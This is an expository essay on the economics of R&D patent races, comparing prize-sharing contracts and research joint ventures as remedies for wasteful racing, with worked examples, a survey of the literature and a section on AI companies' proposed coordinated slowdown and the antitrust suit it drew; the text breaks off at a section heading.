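# Prize-sharing and research joint ventures as remedies for racing in research and development

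## Research races and the agreements meant to calm them

A research race is a contest in which several firms seek the same invention and the first to succeed gets most or all of the reward. Patents create many such races, because the law gives one inventor an exclusive right and can leave a rival who finishes a month later with nothing. Economists have modelled these races formally since the late 1970s, beginning with Loury's *Market structure and innovation* (1979) and work by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz a year later. A recurring worry in this research is that each firm ignores the harm to its rivals when it decides how fast to go.

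Firms could respond by agreeing, before anyone knows who will win, to divide the reward between the winner and the losers or to pool their research. Either way, competitors are agreeing on how hard to compete, which is the kind of agreement competition law is meant to regulate. When do such agreements reduce waste, and when do they suppress research that the public needed? Could the companies now building the most advanced AI systems lawfully make them?

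### Two firms and one drug

Suppose two companies, A and B, are looking for a drug against the same disease, and the first to find it gets the patent. The prize is what winning is worth to the firm itself, here $1 billion in patent profits. The race is winner-take-all, so the loser receives nothing. Each firm has a success rate (called the hazard rate in economics papers), which is its chance of succeeding per unit of time, given that nobody has succeeded yet. A firm working alone with a success rate of 10 per cent a year takes ten years on average to find the drug. If two such firms work independently, the first success comes after five years on average.

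Suppose A can spend another $100 million at the outset to double its success rate, and future money is discounted at an interest rate of 5 per cent. A firm's stake in the race is then worth the prize times its own success rate, divided by the sum of both firms' success rates and the interest rate. The extra spending raises the value of A's stake from $400 million to $571 million and lowers B's from $400 million to $286 million. A's gain of $171 million exceeds the $100 million cost, so A goes ahead.

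But $114 million of that gain came out of B's stake. This is business stealing, the part of a firm's gain from speeding up that its rivals lose. The other $57 million is new value, because the drug will probably arrive sooner. The same calculation gives B a reason to double its rate as well. If both do, each firm holds a stake worth $444 million but has spent an extra $100 million, and is worse off than if neither had sped up.

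The joint optimum is the research effort that maximises the firms' combined profit. If doubling is the only alternative to the current rate, the joint optimum here is for neither firm to double. The social optimum is the effort that maximises value to everyone, including consumers and people harmed, and it may be quite different. If the drug is worth $1.5 billion to everyone combined, including the winner's profit, restraint is still best. But if it is worth $4 billion, because patients gain far more than they pay, both firms should double their rates, and a pact to hold back would leave patients waiting five years on average instead of two and a half.

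Katz and Ordover (1990), in *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, make the same point more generally. A firm that maximises its own profit ignores its effects on other firms and on consumers. An industry-wide agreement makes firms take account of their effects on each other, but not on consumers.

Duplication is a separate kind of waste, in which research repeats what a rival has done or will do and adds little to the chance or speed of success. The example had none, since the two laboratories worked independently and each added its full success rate to the total. If both had tested the same compounds in the same order, the second laboratory would have added almost nothing. Belleflamme (2014), in *Patent races*, counts duplication as the main drawback of a winner-take-all contest and weighs it against the better odds of success when rivals try different ideas. It is hard to say which effect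 is larger in real industries. Belleflamme points out that empirical work is scarce, partly because firms file patents for many reasons besides beating a rival, which makes it difficult even to identify a race.

### Too little research and too much

The older worry among economists was that private firms do too little research. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gave three reasons. Research is risky, and firms cannot insure themselves against failure. Knowledge costs little to pass on, so any price that rewards the inventor also restricts its use. And the inventor captures only part of the value. Arrow observed that if someone discovers that a certain metal withstands great heat, another inventor may test chemically related metals, and no workable patent law could make the second inventor pay for the hint. Economists now call this a spillover,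 the part of one firm's research that benefits rivals without payment. Katz and Ordover cite estimates for 1981 in which the return to society on research was about double the private return in chemicals and non-electrical machinery, and about ten times the private return in scientific instruments. These figures cover whole industries, so they do not show that one more laboratory pursuing a particular patent would be worth its cost.

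The case for the opposite failure goes back to Yoram Barzel's *Optimal Timing of Innovations* (1968), which argued that a race to be first can bring an innovation forward until its whole benefit is lost. Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* later illustrated the argument with land. A farmer's resources earn 200 a year in the East. On an empty plot in the West they would earn less today, but the Western return is rising by 10 a year and will reach 200 in some year *t*. The best plan is to leave the plot empty until *t*. If the first occupant gets the title, however, anyone who waits until then will lose the plot to someone who arrives a year earlier, who could in turn be beaten by someone arriving the year before that. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the first farmer moves ten years early, when the early losses exactly cancel the later surplus and the land adds nothing, on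 balance, to anyone's wealth. A loss this complete requires many equally able farmers who can all foresee the returns, and few real inventions allow that much foresight, but the incentive to rush exists under weaker assumptions too.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, found another source of excessive research. Whoever learns something first can profit by trading on it, and much of that profit is other people's loss. Eli Whitney's cotton gin changed the value of cotton-growing land and the prospects of shipping and warehousing firms, so a person who knew of the machine early could have speculated on these, apart from any income from the patent. Hirshleifer concluded that nobody can presume in advance that firms do too little research, which is a more modest claim than that they do too much, and more useful for the study of races.

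A country might spend too little on research as a whole while a few glamorous problems attract too many laboratories. In *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021), competing firms crowd into the research problems with the highest returns and tackle them too soon. Evidence that research in general is underfunded therefore does not show whether a given race is underfunded.

### Sharing the prize or pooling the work

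Prize-sharing is an ex ante agreement, one made before anyone knows who will win, that gives losers part of the winner's reward. The laboratories stay separate, with their own budgets and plans. The agreement changes only how much a laboratory loses by not winning. Suppose A and B sign a contract under which the winner will pay the loser $300 million. If A doubled its success rate, the value of its stake would now rise by $86 million instead of $171 million. Doubling the rate would cost $100 million, so A stays at its old pace. B does too, even though the contract doesn't mention pace.

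Prize-sharing works much like insurance. Arrow thought that a policy that paid out when a firm failed to develop a new product would greatly weaken the firm's incentive to succeed. Prize-sharing is meant to weaken that incentive when a race has drawn in too much effort, but in a field with too little effort it would do the damage Arrow warned about.

A research joint venture is an agreement by which rivals share research costs, decisions, facilities or results. Katz and Ordover describe forms as varied as separate companies in which the partners all hold equity, consortia with broad programmes of basic research, and start-ups in which several market leaders invest. What a venture can do depends on what the partners pool. If A and B let one committee set both research budgets, the committee will take business stealing into account, because a dollar that A takes from B is no gain to the pair.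 If they close one laboratory and share the other, they also end duplication, but they lose the protection of a second attempt. Graevenitz (2005), in *Integrating Competition Policy and Innovation Policy*, models the choice between one central facility, which saves money if both laboratories would have succeeded, and two facilities, which give the partners a second chance when one fails.

The line between the two remedies is slightly blurred. Under a royalty-free cross-licence, firms agree in advance to let each other use whatever they discover, but each still pays for its own research. Katz and Ordover treat this as ex ante cooperation but not as a joint venture. It pools results, but for the loser it rather resembles prize-sharing, with the share received as technology instead of money.

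### Why the timing of the agreement matters

Firms also share inventions without any such agreement. The winner of a race can sell the loser a licence, and this is common. Economists call this ex post cooperation because it comes after the research has succeeded.

In Graevenitz's model, two firms try to cut their production costs, and sometimes only one succeeds. The other may still end up using the invention, through either a joint venture or a later licence. In a joint venture, the firms choose their research effort together, with their combined profit in mind. With only a later licence, each firm chooses its effort alone, and the two agree a fee after the race. That licence cannot recover the money they have already spent, including any spent on rushing or on repeating each other's experiments.

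Bargaining is also easier beforehand. While A and B have equal chances, neither knows whether it will be paying the $300 million or receiving it, and both can see that the contract saves them money. Once A holds the patent, it has no reason to give anything away. It may want to sell, but knowledge is hard to sell. Arrow noted that a buyer cannot judge what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it for nothing. Katz and Ordover add that a seller who has "loaned" information for evaluation will find it hard to take back.

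Later licences still affect the race, because a firm that expects to be able to buy one if it loses has less to fear from losing and will race a little less hard. Katz and Ordover therefore count the expected value of becoming a licensee, imitating the winner, or continuing towards a second invention as part of what a loser receives. They warn that comparing an ex ante agreement with a world of no sharing overstates the agreement's benefits, since some sharing would have happened anyway.

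### The same question among AI companies

In July 2026 senior figures from several competing AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they included the chief executive of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and they asked for government help in building tools to slow AI development if necessary. They acknowledged an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, which Firm A also faces in the drug example. But A and B wanted to slow down to save money, whereas the signatories were worried about harm to people outside the race.

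On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within a week four paying subscribers had sued the companies. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down, but they object to rivals agreeing to do so and argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. No court had ruled on these allegations when the suit was filed. The complaint alleges only an agreement on pace, with no division of the prize and no pooled research, so even a ruling for the plaintiffs would not by itself decide how the law treats the two remedies described above.

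The uncertainty may matter before any ruling. A 2026 Lawfare essay argues that real and perceived antitrust risk already discourages the leading laboratories from working together on safety. Limited membership is another problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a fear among American laboratories and policymakers that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China, which suggests that an agreement among a few companies would not hold for long. Katz and Ordover remarked in 1990 that firms aiming to slow technical progress would want the broadest possible membership. They saw this as a reason for suspicion, but a slowdown for safety would need broad membership too.

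## Why a race for one prize draws too much research

The drug example was a small version of Loury's 1979 model, in which a firm's only decision is how large a lump sum to commit at the start. That sum determines its success rate for as long as the race lasts. Later models let firms spend over time, watch each other and fall behind. Several of Loury's results change in these models, but his finding that each firm spends more than the joint optimum holds up well as long as the firms stay level and the loser gets nothing.

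### Paying for the whole race at the start

Write *P* for the prize, *r* for the interest rate, *h* for a firm's own success rate and *k* for the combined success rate of its rivals. With any number of rivals, the formula from the drug example puts the firm's stake at

*P* × *h* / (*r* + *h* + *k*)

and its expected profit is this amount minus the lump sum. A slightly higher *h* raises the firm's stake, and it also raises the combined stake of all the firms, but by less. The private gain is larger than the combined gain by a factor of (*r* + *k*) / *r*. In the drug example the factor was 0.15 / 0.05, or three, which is the ratio of A's $171 million gain to the $57 million of new value. The gap widens as rivals become faster or more numerous, and also as firms become more patient, because a patient firm gains little from an earlier date and a great deal from being first.

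More rivals also make each firm spend less, even though the race as a whole draws too much research. A would pay $100 million to double its success rate against B alone. Against seven rivals as fast as B, doubling would add only $93 million to A's stake, so A would decline. A must spend the money at the start whether or not it wins, and more rivals make it less likely to win. The invention still arrives sooner with more firms. Eight firms at the original rate take one and a quarter years on average, while two firms that have both doubled their rate take two and a half.

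Suppose any firm can enter the race by spending $100 million on a laboratory with a success rate of 10 per cent a year. With two laboratories, the combined stake is $800 million and the combined profit is $600 million, the most the firms can jointly earn. A third firm would hold a stake worth $286 million, so it enters. But it raises the combined stake by only $57 million and takes the other $229 million from the two firms already racing. Entry continues until there are nine firms, each with a stake of $105 million. Their combined profit is then $47 million, and a tenth firm would lose money.

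Loury proved a general version of this. If small laboratories are inefficient because the first dollars spent on research achieve less than later ones, too many firms enter before expected profit falls to zero. His comparison ignores any value the invention has beyond the prize. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, notes that Dasgupta and Stiglitz, using almost the same model, left open whether a market has more firms than a planner would choose.

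Loury said that each firm invests too much, while Castañeda Sabido's 1994 survey, *R & D Investment in Strategic Settings*, reports that firms which pay up front put in too little effort. The two claims are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Loury holds the number of firms fixed and asks whether each should spend less. If a planner can also choose the number of laboratories, the best plan has fewer of them, each large enough to maximize its success rate per dollar. Free entry produces too many laboratories, each below that size.

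### When spending buys a share of the chance

If firms are extremely patient, the interest rate drops out of the formula and a firm's stake becomes the prize times its share of the total success rate. If success rates are also proportional to spending, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Gordon Tullock had already used this game to study rent-seeking, in which people spend money to capture a favour such as a monopoly licence without creating anything new. Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, established the link between patent races and rent-seeking, so results about one carry over to the other.

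When *n* equal firms compete for a prize *P*, each spends *P*(*n* − 1)/*n*². For a prize of 100, two firms spend 25 each, or half the prize in total, while ten firms spend 9 each, or 90 in total. Nobody minds waiting in this limiting case, so an earlier date is worth nothing and virtually all the spending is waste. Real firms do care about dates, so the contest is best treated as the limit that a race approaches as firms become more patient.

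Total spending also depends on whether firms can see what others have spent. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) models firms that choose their spending in turn, each observing the commitments of those before it. Four firms choosing in sequence spend about 91 per cent of the prize's value, slightly more than ten firms spend when they choose simultaneously. An early firm spends heavily to discourage later firms, which do cut back, but by less than the early firm's extra spending.

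### Paying as the race goes on

Most research spending is spread over time, since a company pays its scientists month by month and can stop when a rival gets the patent. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed only this part of Loury's model, adding a running cost that each firm pays until one of them succeeds. As in Loury's model, a given number of firms spend too much, and free entry attracts too many of them. But more rivals now make each firm spend more per year rather than less, and under free entry each laboratory is too large rather than too small.

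The reason lies in what a firm gives up by winning. Before anyone succeeds, a place in the race is an asset, because it may lead to the prize. Call its value to one firm *v*, and let *c*(*h*) be the yearly cost of running at success rate *h*. Holding the asset has to pay the going rate of interest, so

*rv* = *h*(*P* − *v*) − *kv* − *c*(*h*).

The first term on the right is the firm's chance of winning times its gain from winning. That gain is *P* − *v* and not *P*, because the firm collects the prize but no longer has a place in a race. The second term is the chance that a rival wins, times the loss of *v*. The third is the running cost. A firm choosing its own pace raises *h* until the cost of a little more success rate equals what it would bring:

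marginal cost = *P* − *v*.

Two firms acting as one would look at the same event differently. When either succeeds, the pair collects one prize and gives up both places in the race. Writing *W* for the value of both places together, their rule is

marginal cost = *P* − *W*.

Doraszelski (2008) sets out and compares both rules in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*. In a winner-take-all race, *W* is larger than *v*, so a coordinating pair stops adding effort sooner than a racing firm does. Racing cannot leave the two firms better off in total than coordinating, because a coordinating pair could always choose the racing pace if it earned them more.

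### A worked example

In this example, two identical firms compete for a prize of 100, and the interest rate is 0.1. Each firm's running cost is 250 times the square of its success rate, so its marginal cost is 500 times that rate.

At the joint optimum, each firm has a success rate of 0.10 and spends 2.5 a year. The pair's places in the race are worth 50 in total. Marginal cost, 500 × 0.10 = 50, equals the prize minus the pair's value, as the rule requires.

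Each firm, acting alone, has a reason to raise its success rate above 0.10. Winning would bring A a net 75, because A would give up a position in the race worth 25, while a little more speed costs it only 50 per unit of success rate. If B stays at 0.10, A does best at about 0.146, which raises the value of A's position from 25 to 26.8 and lowers B's from 25 to 21.7. B's best reply is about 0.153, A adjusts again, and the two settle at about 0.154 each. Each firm's position is then worth 23.2, down from 25 at the start, and marginal cost is about 76.8, which equals the prize minus that 23.2.

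| | Joint optimum | Winner-take-all race |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of each firm | 0.100 | 0.154 |
| Expected years to invention | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Running cost per firm per year | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| Present value of the prize | 66.67 | 75.43 |
| Present value of both firms' costs | 16.67 | 28.95 |
| Combined value | 50.00 | 46.48 |

Racing more than doubles yearly spending but lowers the firms' combined value by only 7 per cent, because the prize arrives sooner. This raises the prize's present value by about 8.8, while the firms spend an extra 12.3, and the loss is the difference. The size of the loss depends especially on the interest rate. At a rate of 0.01, the joint optimum is much slower, at 0.04 each, and is worth 80 in total. Racing firms still choose about 0.136 each, which leaves them with a combined 63.6, a fifth less. In Doraszelski's own winner-take-all example, which uses a different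 prize and cost, effort per firm is almost double the joint optimum and the combined value is about 12 per cent lower.

The example also shows why Lee and Wilde's answer about rivals differs from Loury's. With the same prize and costs, a firm with no rivals would choose a success rate of 0.124 and spend 3.8 a year. It spends 5.9 with one rival and about 7.0 with two. Each new rival lowers the value of being in the race, from 38 to 23 to 16. A firm gives up that value when it wins, so with more rivals it gains more by winning and spends more to win. In Loury's model, a rival lowers the chance that money the firm has already committed will win the prize. In Lee and Wilde's model, a rival also shortens the time for which the firm has to pay.

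Even so, the contrast is smaller than it looks. Vickers objects that it compares a lump sum with a yearly rate, and credits the economist Jennifer Reinganum with observing that a firm's expected total spending may fall as its yearly spending rises. In this example, the present value of one firm's expected spending falls from 17.1 when it is alone to 14.5 with one rival and 11.7 with two, because the firms spend faster but for a shorter time.

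Which version fits depends on the industry. Castañeda Sabido recommends Loury's where laboratories and equipment make up most of the cost. Vickers combined the two versions in a model where firms buy equipment at the start and pay researchers until someone succeeds, but could not determine whether more rivals lead a firm to use more or less of either. Evidence across industries does little to settle the choice, because industries differ in much besides the number of firms, and successful research can itself leave an industry concentrated. Castañeda Sabido nevertheless reads a 1967 paper by Frederic Scherer, which associated more concentrated industries with more research, as support for Loury's version.

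### Speed, risk and the number of projects

The joint optimum in the example is also the social optimum only if the prize equals the invention's full value to society. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition in research can push innovation past the social optimum. They added that a market may do its research too fast while taking too little risk. Because pace and risk are separate choices, an agreement that only slows research may still leave firms passing over risky projects worth trying.

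In 1987, Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz challenged the earlier models for allowing each firm only one project. In their model, firms may run as many as they like, and the market outcome matches the planner's, provided that private and social benefits are equal. The number of firms makes no difference. Castañeda Sabido attributes the efficient outcome to the absence of time in their model, where several projects can succeed but none is first. He rebuilt the model as a race in which the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. Firms could still run many projects, and the number of firms still had no effect on the incentive to innovate, but the inefficiency returned. The overspending therefore comes from rewarding whoever is first, and it occurs even when firms can run many projects.

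Another objection is that firms can change their effort during a race, whereas the firms in Loury's and Lee and Wilde's models choose it once. Reinganum built a model that allowed such changes, and effort rose as time passed. Vickers traced the rise to two peculiarities of the model, which discounted costs but not the prize and had a fixed final date. Without them, effort stays constant at the level given by Lee and Wilde's simpler model. If nobody has succeeded by next year, the firms face the same race as this year, so they have no reason to change their effort.

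That argument works only because, in these models, past research does not affect a firm's chance of success. A firm that has searched for ten years is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than one that started today and spends the same amount. Vickers concludes that these are not strictly models of races, because no firm can be ahead.

### Leads and leapfrogging

In the first model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), a firm's success rate rises with the time it has spent on research. Each firm either does research at a fixed yearly cost or quits for good. The prize is large enough to make the whole effort worthwhile for one firm but not for two. If firm A starts one day before firm B, B drops out immediately.

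The argument works backwards from a later point in the race. If both firms stayed in, A would be the first to have enough experience to make continuing worthwhile even against a rival that never quit. B would still expect a loss at that point, so it would leave. Both firms can foresee this, so B can't hope to drive A out earlier and has no reason to spend anything in the meantime. B gives up because it has no way to overtake A in experience, even though its chance of winning by luck would have been almost as good as A's. A then does its research alone, and the wasteful race never takes place.

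This stark conclusion depends on fine details of the model. Steven Lippman and Kevin McCardle, whose work Castañeda Sabido reviews, let firms decide whether to continue only at fixed intervals instead of at every instant. Other outcomes then become possible, including one in which the leader quits. The prediction also fails if the prize is large enough to support two firms to the finish, because then neither has to leave.

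Competition returns when the follower can leapfrog the leader. This may happen because research has stages and the follower finishes one first, or because firms learn late about each other's progress. Fudenberg and colleagues study this delay in learning with a race over a fixed number of steps. In each period a firm can take no step, one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost of one, and it sees its rival's choice only afterwards. Say the prize is 100, a single step costs 5, a double step costs 15, and four steps remain. A firm with no rival would take four single steps and keep 80. Two firms that start level will both take double steps. They finish together after two periods, having spent 30 each, and each has an even chance of the prize. Each therefore expects to keep 20, for a total of 40, which is half of what a lone firm would keep.

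When one firm is a step behind, it sometimes quits and sometimes sprints, hoping that the leader has taken only a single step. The leader must also sprint sometimes, or the follower would always catch up. If the follower is two steps behind, it quits and the leader returns to the slower pace. An agreement to slow down would therefore save the most when the firms are level, and little once one has a clear lead. A larger prize makes level firms sprint over a longer stretch of the race. In this model, that extra effort is a loss to society unless the earlier discovery is worth the added expense.

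Firms in this race spend less when they can observe their rivals sooner. As the delay shrinks towards zero, even a firm one step behind gives up, and only firms that are level keep spending heavily. In Hinnosaar's contest, by contrast, letting firms see each other's spending raised the total. Hinnosaar's firms commit once, so an early firm overspends in order to be seen. Firms in the step race can keep changing their spending, so a leader can wait to respond until it sees a challenge coming and doesn't need to spend heavily in advance.

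Real research is uncertain as well as gradual, so a firm that falls behind rarely gives up completely. Vickers studied a contest in which each stage takes a random time and the prize goes to the first firm to get a set number of stages ahead. Both firms work hard while they are close. After one pulls ahead, both slow down markedly but neither stops, and the leader usually wins. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) find the same kind of discouragement in contests made up of many battles. It keeps the contestants' total spending below the value of the prize, even when the series could go on forever. They also describe a contest in which changes in the surrounding environment maintain the contestants' incentives, and total spending nearly equals the value of the prize.

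## When rival research is not excessive

In the worked example, the prize of 100 was also the invention's full value to society, so the success rate that was best for the two firms together was also best for society. Inventors rarely capture that much. Suppose instead that the invention is worth 200, with 100 going to the winner and 100 to customers and other outsiders. The firms' incentives haven't changed, so each still chooses a success rate of about 0.154 in the race, and the joint optimum is still 0.100. But the social optimum rises to about 0.156. The race comes close to this rate because each firm ignores both its rival's loss and the outsiders' gain, and the two effects nearly cancel.

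An agreement that brought both firms back to 0.100 would raise their combined profit by 3.5. But outsiders would wait five years on average instead of 3.3 and lose 8.8, so society would lose 5.2 overall.

Returning to the joint optimum helps society only if the invention is worth less than about 140. Between 140 and 195, the firms race too fast, but the joint optimum would be even worse, so only a milder slowdown would help. Above 195, the racing firms are too slow. These thresholds depend heavily on the interest rate. At 1 per cent instead of 10, they rise to about 320 and 1,000, because society then loses little by getting the invention later, while the firms still spend heavily to be first.

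### When the prize is larger than the value

Some of a winner's profit may come from the makers of an older product. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, describe an innovator who takes all the profit of the good it replaces, although society gains only the improvement. If 50 of the winner's 100 comes from an older product and customers gain nothing extra, the invention is worth only 50 to society. The social optimum is then about 0.062, well below even the joint optimum. Moving from the race to the joint optimum would raise the value to society from 8.8 to 16.7, out of a possible 19.1.

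The arithmetic is the same if the invention creates 100 of profit and does 50 of damage to outsiders, for example through pollution. If the damage exceeds 100, no research at all would be best for society, yet firms maximizing their joint profit would still deliver the invention in five years on average. Firms can also cause harm by skipping testing to finish sooner, a possibility central to models of AI races.

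### What a second laboratory adds

So far each laboratory has added its full success rate to the total. In practice, whether it does depends on how its approach relates to its rival's. Suppose two laboratories each have a 30 per cent chance of finding an invention worth 100, and the winner gets the full value. If both succeed, each is equally likely to get the patent.

| How the two approaches relate | Chance that at least one succeeds | Value the second laboratory adds | What the second laboratory expects to earn |
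|---|---|---|---|
| They succeed or fail together | 30% | 0 | 15 |
| They are independent | 51% | 21 | 25.5 |
| At most one of them can work | 60% | 30 | 30 |

If the approaches are identical, any second laboratory that costs less than 15 will enter, and all its spending is duplication. If they are independent, entry is wasteful only when the laboratory costs between 21 and 25.5. If at most one can work, the second laboratory takes nothing from the first. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, note that basic research is sometimes like this, because a problem has one right approach and nobody knows in advance which it is. They argue that society should usually hold a portfolio of projects on any problem worth pursuing, and should tolerate some repeated discoveries as a result.

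There can also be too little rival research when the prize is smaller than the invention's value. If the invention is worth 200 to society and the winner still gets 100, an independent second laboratory adds 42 to the expected social value but expects to earn only 25.5. A laboratory costing 30 would stay out, although society would gain by having it.

### Why rivals crowd together

Laboratories also choose how similar their approaches will be. In the table, a laboratory that switches from its rival's approach to an independent one adds 21 to the combined value but gains only 10.5 itself. The rest goes to the rival, which is now more likely to succeed alone. If the independent approach costs an extra 15, the laboratory will keep using its rival's approach, although switching would leave society better off by 6.

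Dasgupta and Maskin proved a general result for two rivals who choose from a range of projects in which more unusual projects cost more. The rivals choose projects that are too similar, even when the winner receives the full social value of its invention. This result depends on the cost assumption. In a 1986 model by Sudipto Bhattacharya and Dilip Mookherjee, unusual projects do not cost more, and firms that are not too averse to risk specialise as much as a planner would want.

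Rivals may also take too much risk. Suppose two laboratories are developing a product. Society uses only the better version, and its maker earns that version's full value. Laboratory B's version will be worth between 4 and 5, with every value equally likely. Laboratory A can choose the same range or a wider one, from 3 to 6, with the same average. The wider range raises A's expected earnings by 0.28, so A would pay up to that much for it. But it raises the expected value to society by only 0.22, because B now loses some contests in which it has done well. This bias arises only if good results are common enough, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz found the opposite bias, that a market may take too little risk. Theory alone doesn't determine whether a given industry takes too much or too little.

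Dasgupta and Maskin left open whether the market spends too much on research overall. In their model, rival laboratories spend too much trying to beat each other and too little on pursuing different approaches. An agreement that only slowed both laboratories would leave them pursuing the same approach.

### Learning from a rival's failures

Firms can learn from a rival's failure. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, give the example of Alzheimer's disease, where failed trials of drugs against amyloid plaques in the brain helped other companies decide what to try next. In their model, two firms choose between an established method that succeeds at a known rate and an innovative one that may be faster or may never work. If the innovative method works for one firm, it works for both, though one firm may be better at using it. Each firm sees what the other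 is trying, so both become more pessimistic about the innovative method the longer either one tries it without success.

Suppose the interest rate is 10 per cent and the established method has a success rate of 10 per cent a year. The innovative method, if it works, gives the stronger firm a rate of 30 per cent and the weaker firm 20 per cent. On its own, the weaker firm would abandon the innovative method once the chance that it works fell below 50 per cent. A cartel maximising the firms' combined profit would move the weaker firm to the established method much sooner, at about 67 per cent, because the weaker firm's failures would discourage the stronger one too early. In a winner-take-all race, the weaker firm persists until the chance falls to about 45 per cent, because it benefits from discouraging its rival.

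Racing firms therefore put too much effort into the innovative method compared with the cartel. Das and Klein called this excessive duplication, but in the version published in 2024 they call it "clustered" search. With these numbers, the expected wait is shortest when the winner gets two-thirds of the reward and the loser one-third, while an equal split produces the same longer wait as the cartel. If the racing firms are equally able, they behave as the cartel would want however the reward is split.

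This is a reason to share only part of a prize, but the model holds total research fixed, so it leaves out the overspending that makes most races costly. The supporting evidence is also indirect. Das and Klein point out that pharmaceutical research became less productive and more concentrated in risky areas between 1990 and 2010, when many countries strengthened their drug patents. Other changes in the industry could also have caused these shifts.

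### Measuring the two effects of rivals' research

To tell whether research is excessive, a study must separate spillovers from business stealing. *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) does this with two measures of how close any two American companies are. Companies are close in technology if they patent in the same fields, and close in products if they sell in the same industries. The researchers could then compare how a company is affected by research at firms close to it in technology and by research at firms close to it in products. They used changes in federal and state tax incentives for research to check that the effects were causal. They estimated that the social return to research was at least twice the private return.

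Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the exercise with data up to 2015 and 1,985 firms instead of 705. A company's market value relative to its capital was about 3 per cent higher when firms with similar technology had 10 per cent more accumulated research, and about 0.8 per cent lower when firms with similar products did. They estimated the social return on an extra dollar of research at 57.7 per cent a year and the private return at 13.6 per cent, compared with 55.0 and 20.7 per cent for the original sample.

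On Lucking and colleagues' figures, about 10 of the 13.6 percentage points of the private return to research are output taken from competitors, and only 3.5 are output that the research adds at the firm itself. Firms' incentive to do research is therefore largely business stealing, much as the race models suppose. But spillovers to other firms are worth about 54 points, far more than the stolen business.

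These numbers are rough. The calculation treats all firms as equal in size and equally connected to others, and assumes that half of the market value lost to a rival reflects lost output and the other half lower prices. When the researchers relied on tax changes alone, the estimated benefit of neighbours' research to market value fell by two-thirds. The social return is calculated from a separate estimate for productivity, which held up under the same test. Returns also vary across industries and firms. Bloom and colleagues found lower social returns to research by smaller firms, which tend to work in technological niches where fewer others can use their results.

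Studies of the whole economy also suggest that research is not excessive. Jones and Williams (1998), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, concluded that the optimal level of research spending is at least two to four times the actual level. To define the social return, they imagine that society consumes one unit less today, spends it on research, and then cuts tomorrow's research by enough to leave later knowledge unchanged. The social return is the extra consumption tomorrow. In the 1997 working version, they took a cautious estimate of this return, about 30 per cent, from earlier studies and compared it with a 7 per cent return on the stock market. In their model, the ratio of the two, roughly four, equals the ratio of optimal to actual research spending. The model allows for some duplication of research, and they argue that the usual estimates understate the social return.

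Jones and Williams checked this conclusion in a 1999 paper without relying on those estimates. They built a growth model in which duplication and new products taking profits from older ones encourage too much research, while spillovers and the value that inventors fail to capture encourage too little. Nearly every version they tried produced too little research. Research was excessive only when duplication was extremely strong and the interest rate was very high. More recently, Jones and Summers estimated that the benefits of innovation are worth many times its cost.

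### Too little research overall, too much in one race

All these estimates average over many projects, most of which are probably not in a close race. Like the 1981 figures for whole industries, they do not show whether a particular race is underfunded.

Hopenhayn and Squintani show how researchers can crowd into one problem even when their total number is fixed. Their simplest example has two researchers, two periods and two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. In each period, a researcher working alone on a problem has a three-in-eight chance of solving it, and two working on the same problem have a one-in-two chance between them. The best plan is to start with one researcher on each problem, since the more valuable problem will still be available in the next period if nobody solves it. When the researchers compete, both start on the more valuable problem, because each would earn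 less by leaving it to the other.

The loss is only about 2 per cent in this example, but it can reach about 20 per cent in a larger version with many problems. Stronger patents don't help, because the distortion remains even when inventors receive the full value of their work. A general research subsidy could draw more people into the crowded field unless it favoured neglected fields.

If research elsewhere is underfunded, the case for reducing racing in a crowded field may be even stronger. A scientist who moves from the crowded field to an underfunded one could do work whose value to society is several times its cost. That benefit disappears if the company pays out the savings to shareholders instead.

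### How to recognise a wasteful race

No single study measures all of the following conditions for one race, but an observer could look for them in a particular industry. Serious harm to outsiders can make a race wasteful by itself. Otherwise, the case for calling it wasteful depends on several of the conditions holding together.

- The winner keeps most of the invention's value. In the worked example at 10 per cent interest, the prize had to exceed about half of that value for any slowdown to help, and about 70 per cent for a full return to the joint optimum to help. Comparing what customers pay with what the product saves or earns them gives a rough idea of the share. Profit taken from older products counts towards the prize but not towards the value.
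- A short delay costs a firm far more than it costs users. Past product launches can show how soon the runner-up was ready and how much less it earned.
- The laboratories are trying much the same thing. Patent filings and clinical trial registers can reveal shared approaches, and so can a record of rival projects failing for the same reason.
- The losers' work is of little use outside the race. If later patents in other fields build on it, or if it leads to different products, much of the apparent duplication has a value of its own.
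- The people and equipment have better uses elsewhere. Hiring records can show whether scientists who leave the field move to neglected problems or to another laboratory in the same race.

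## Dividing the prize between winner and losers

Under a prize-sharing contract, each firm chooses its own pace, so the contract's effect depends on how much the loser receives. The right amount can be calculated from the worked example, in which two identical firms race for a prize of 100 at 10 per cent interest.

### The share that restores the joint optimum

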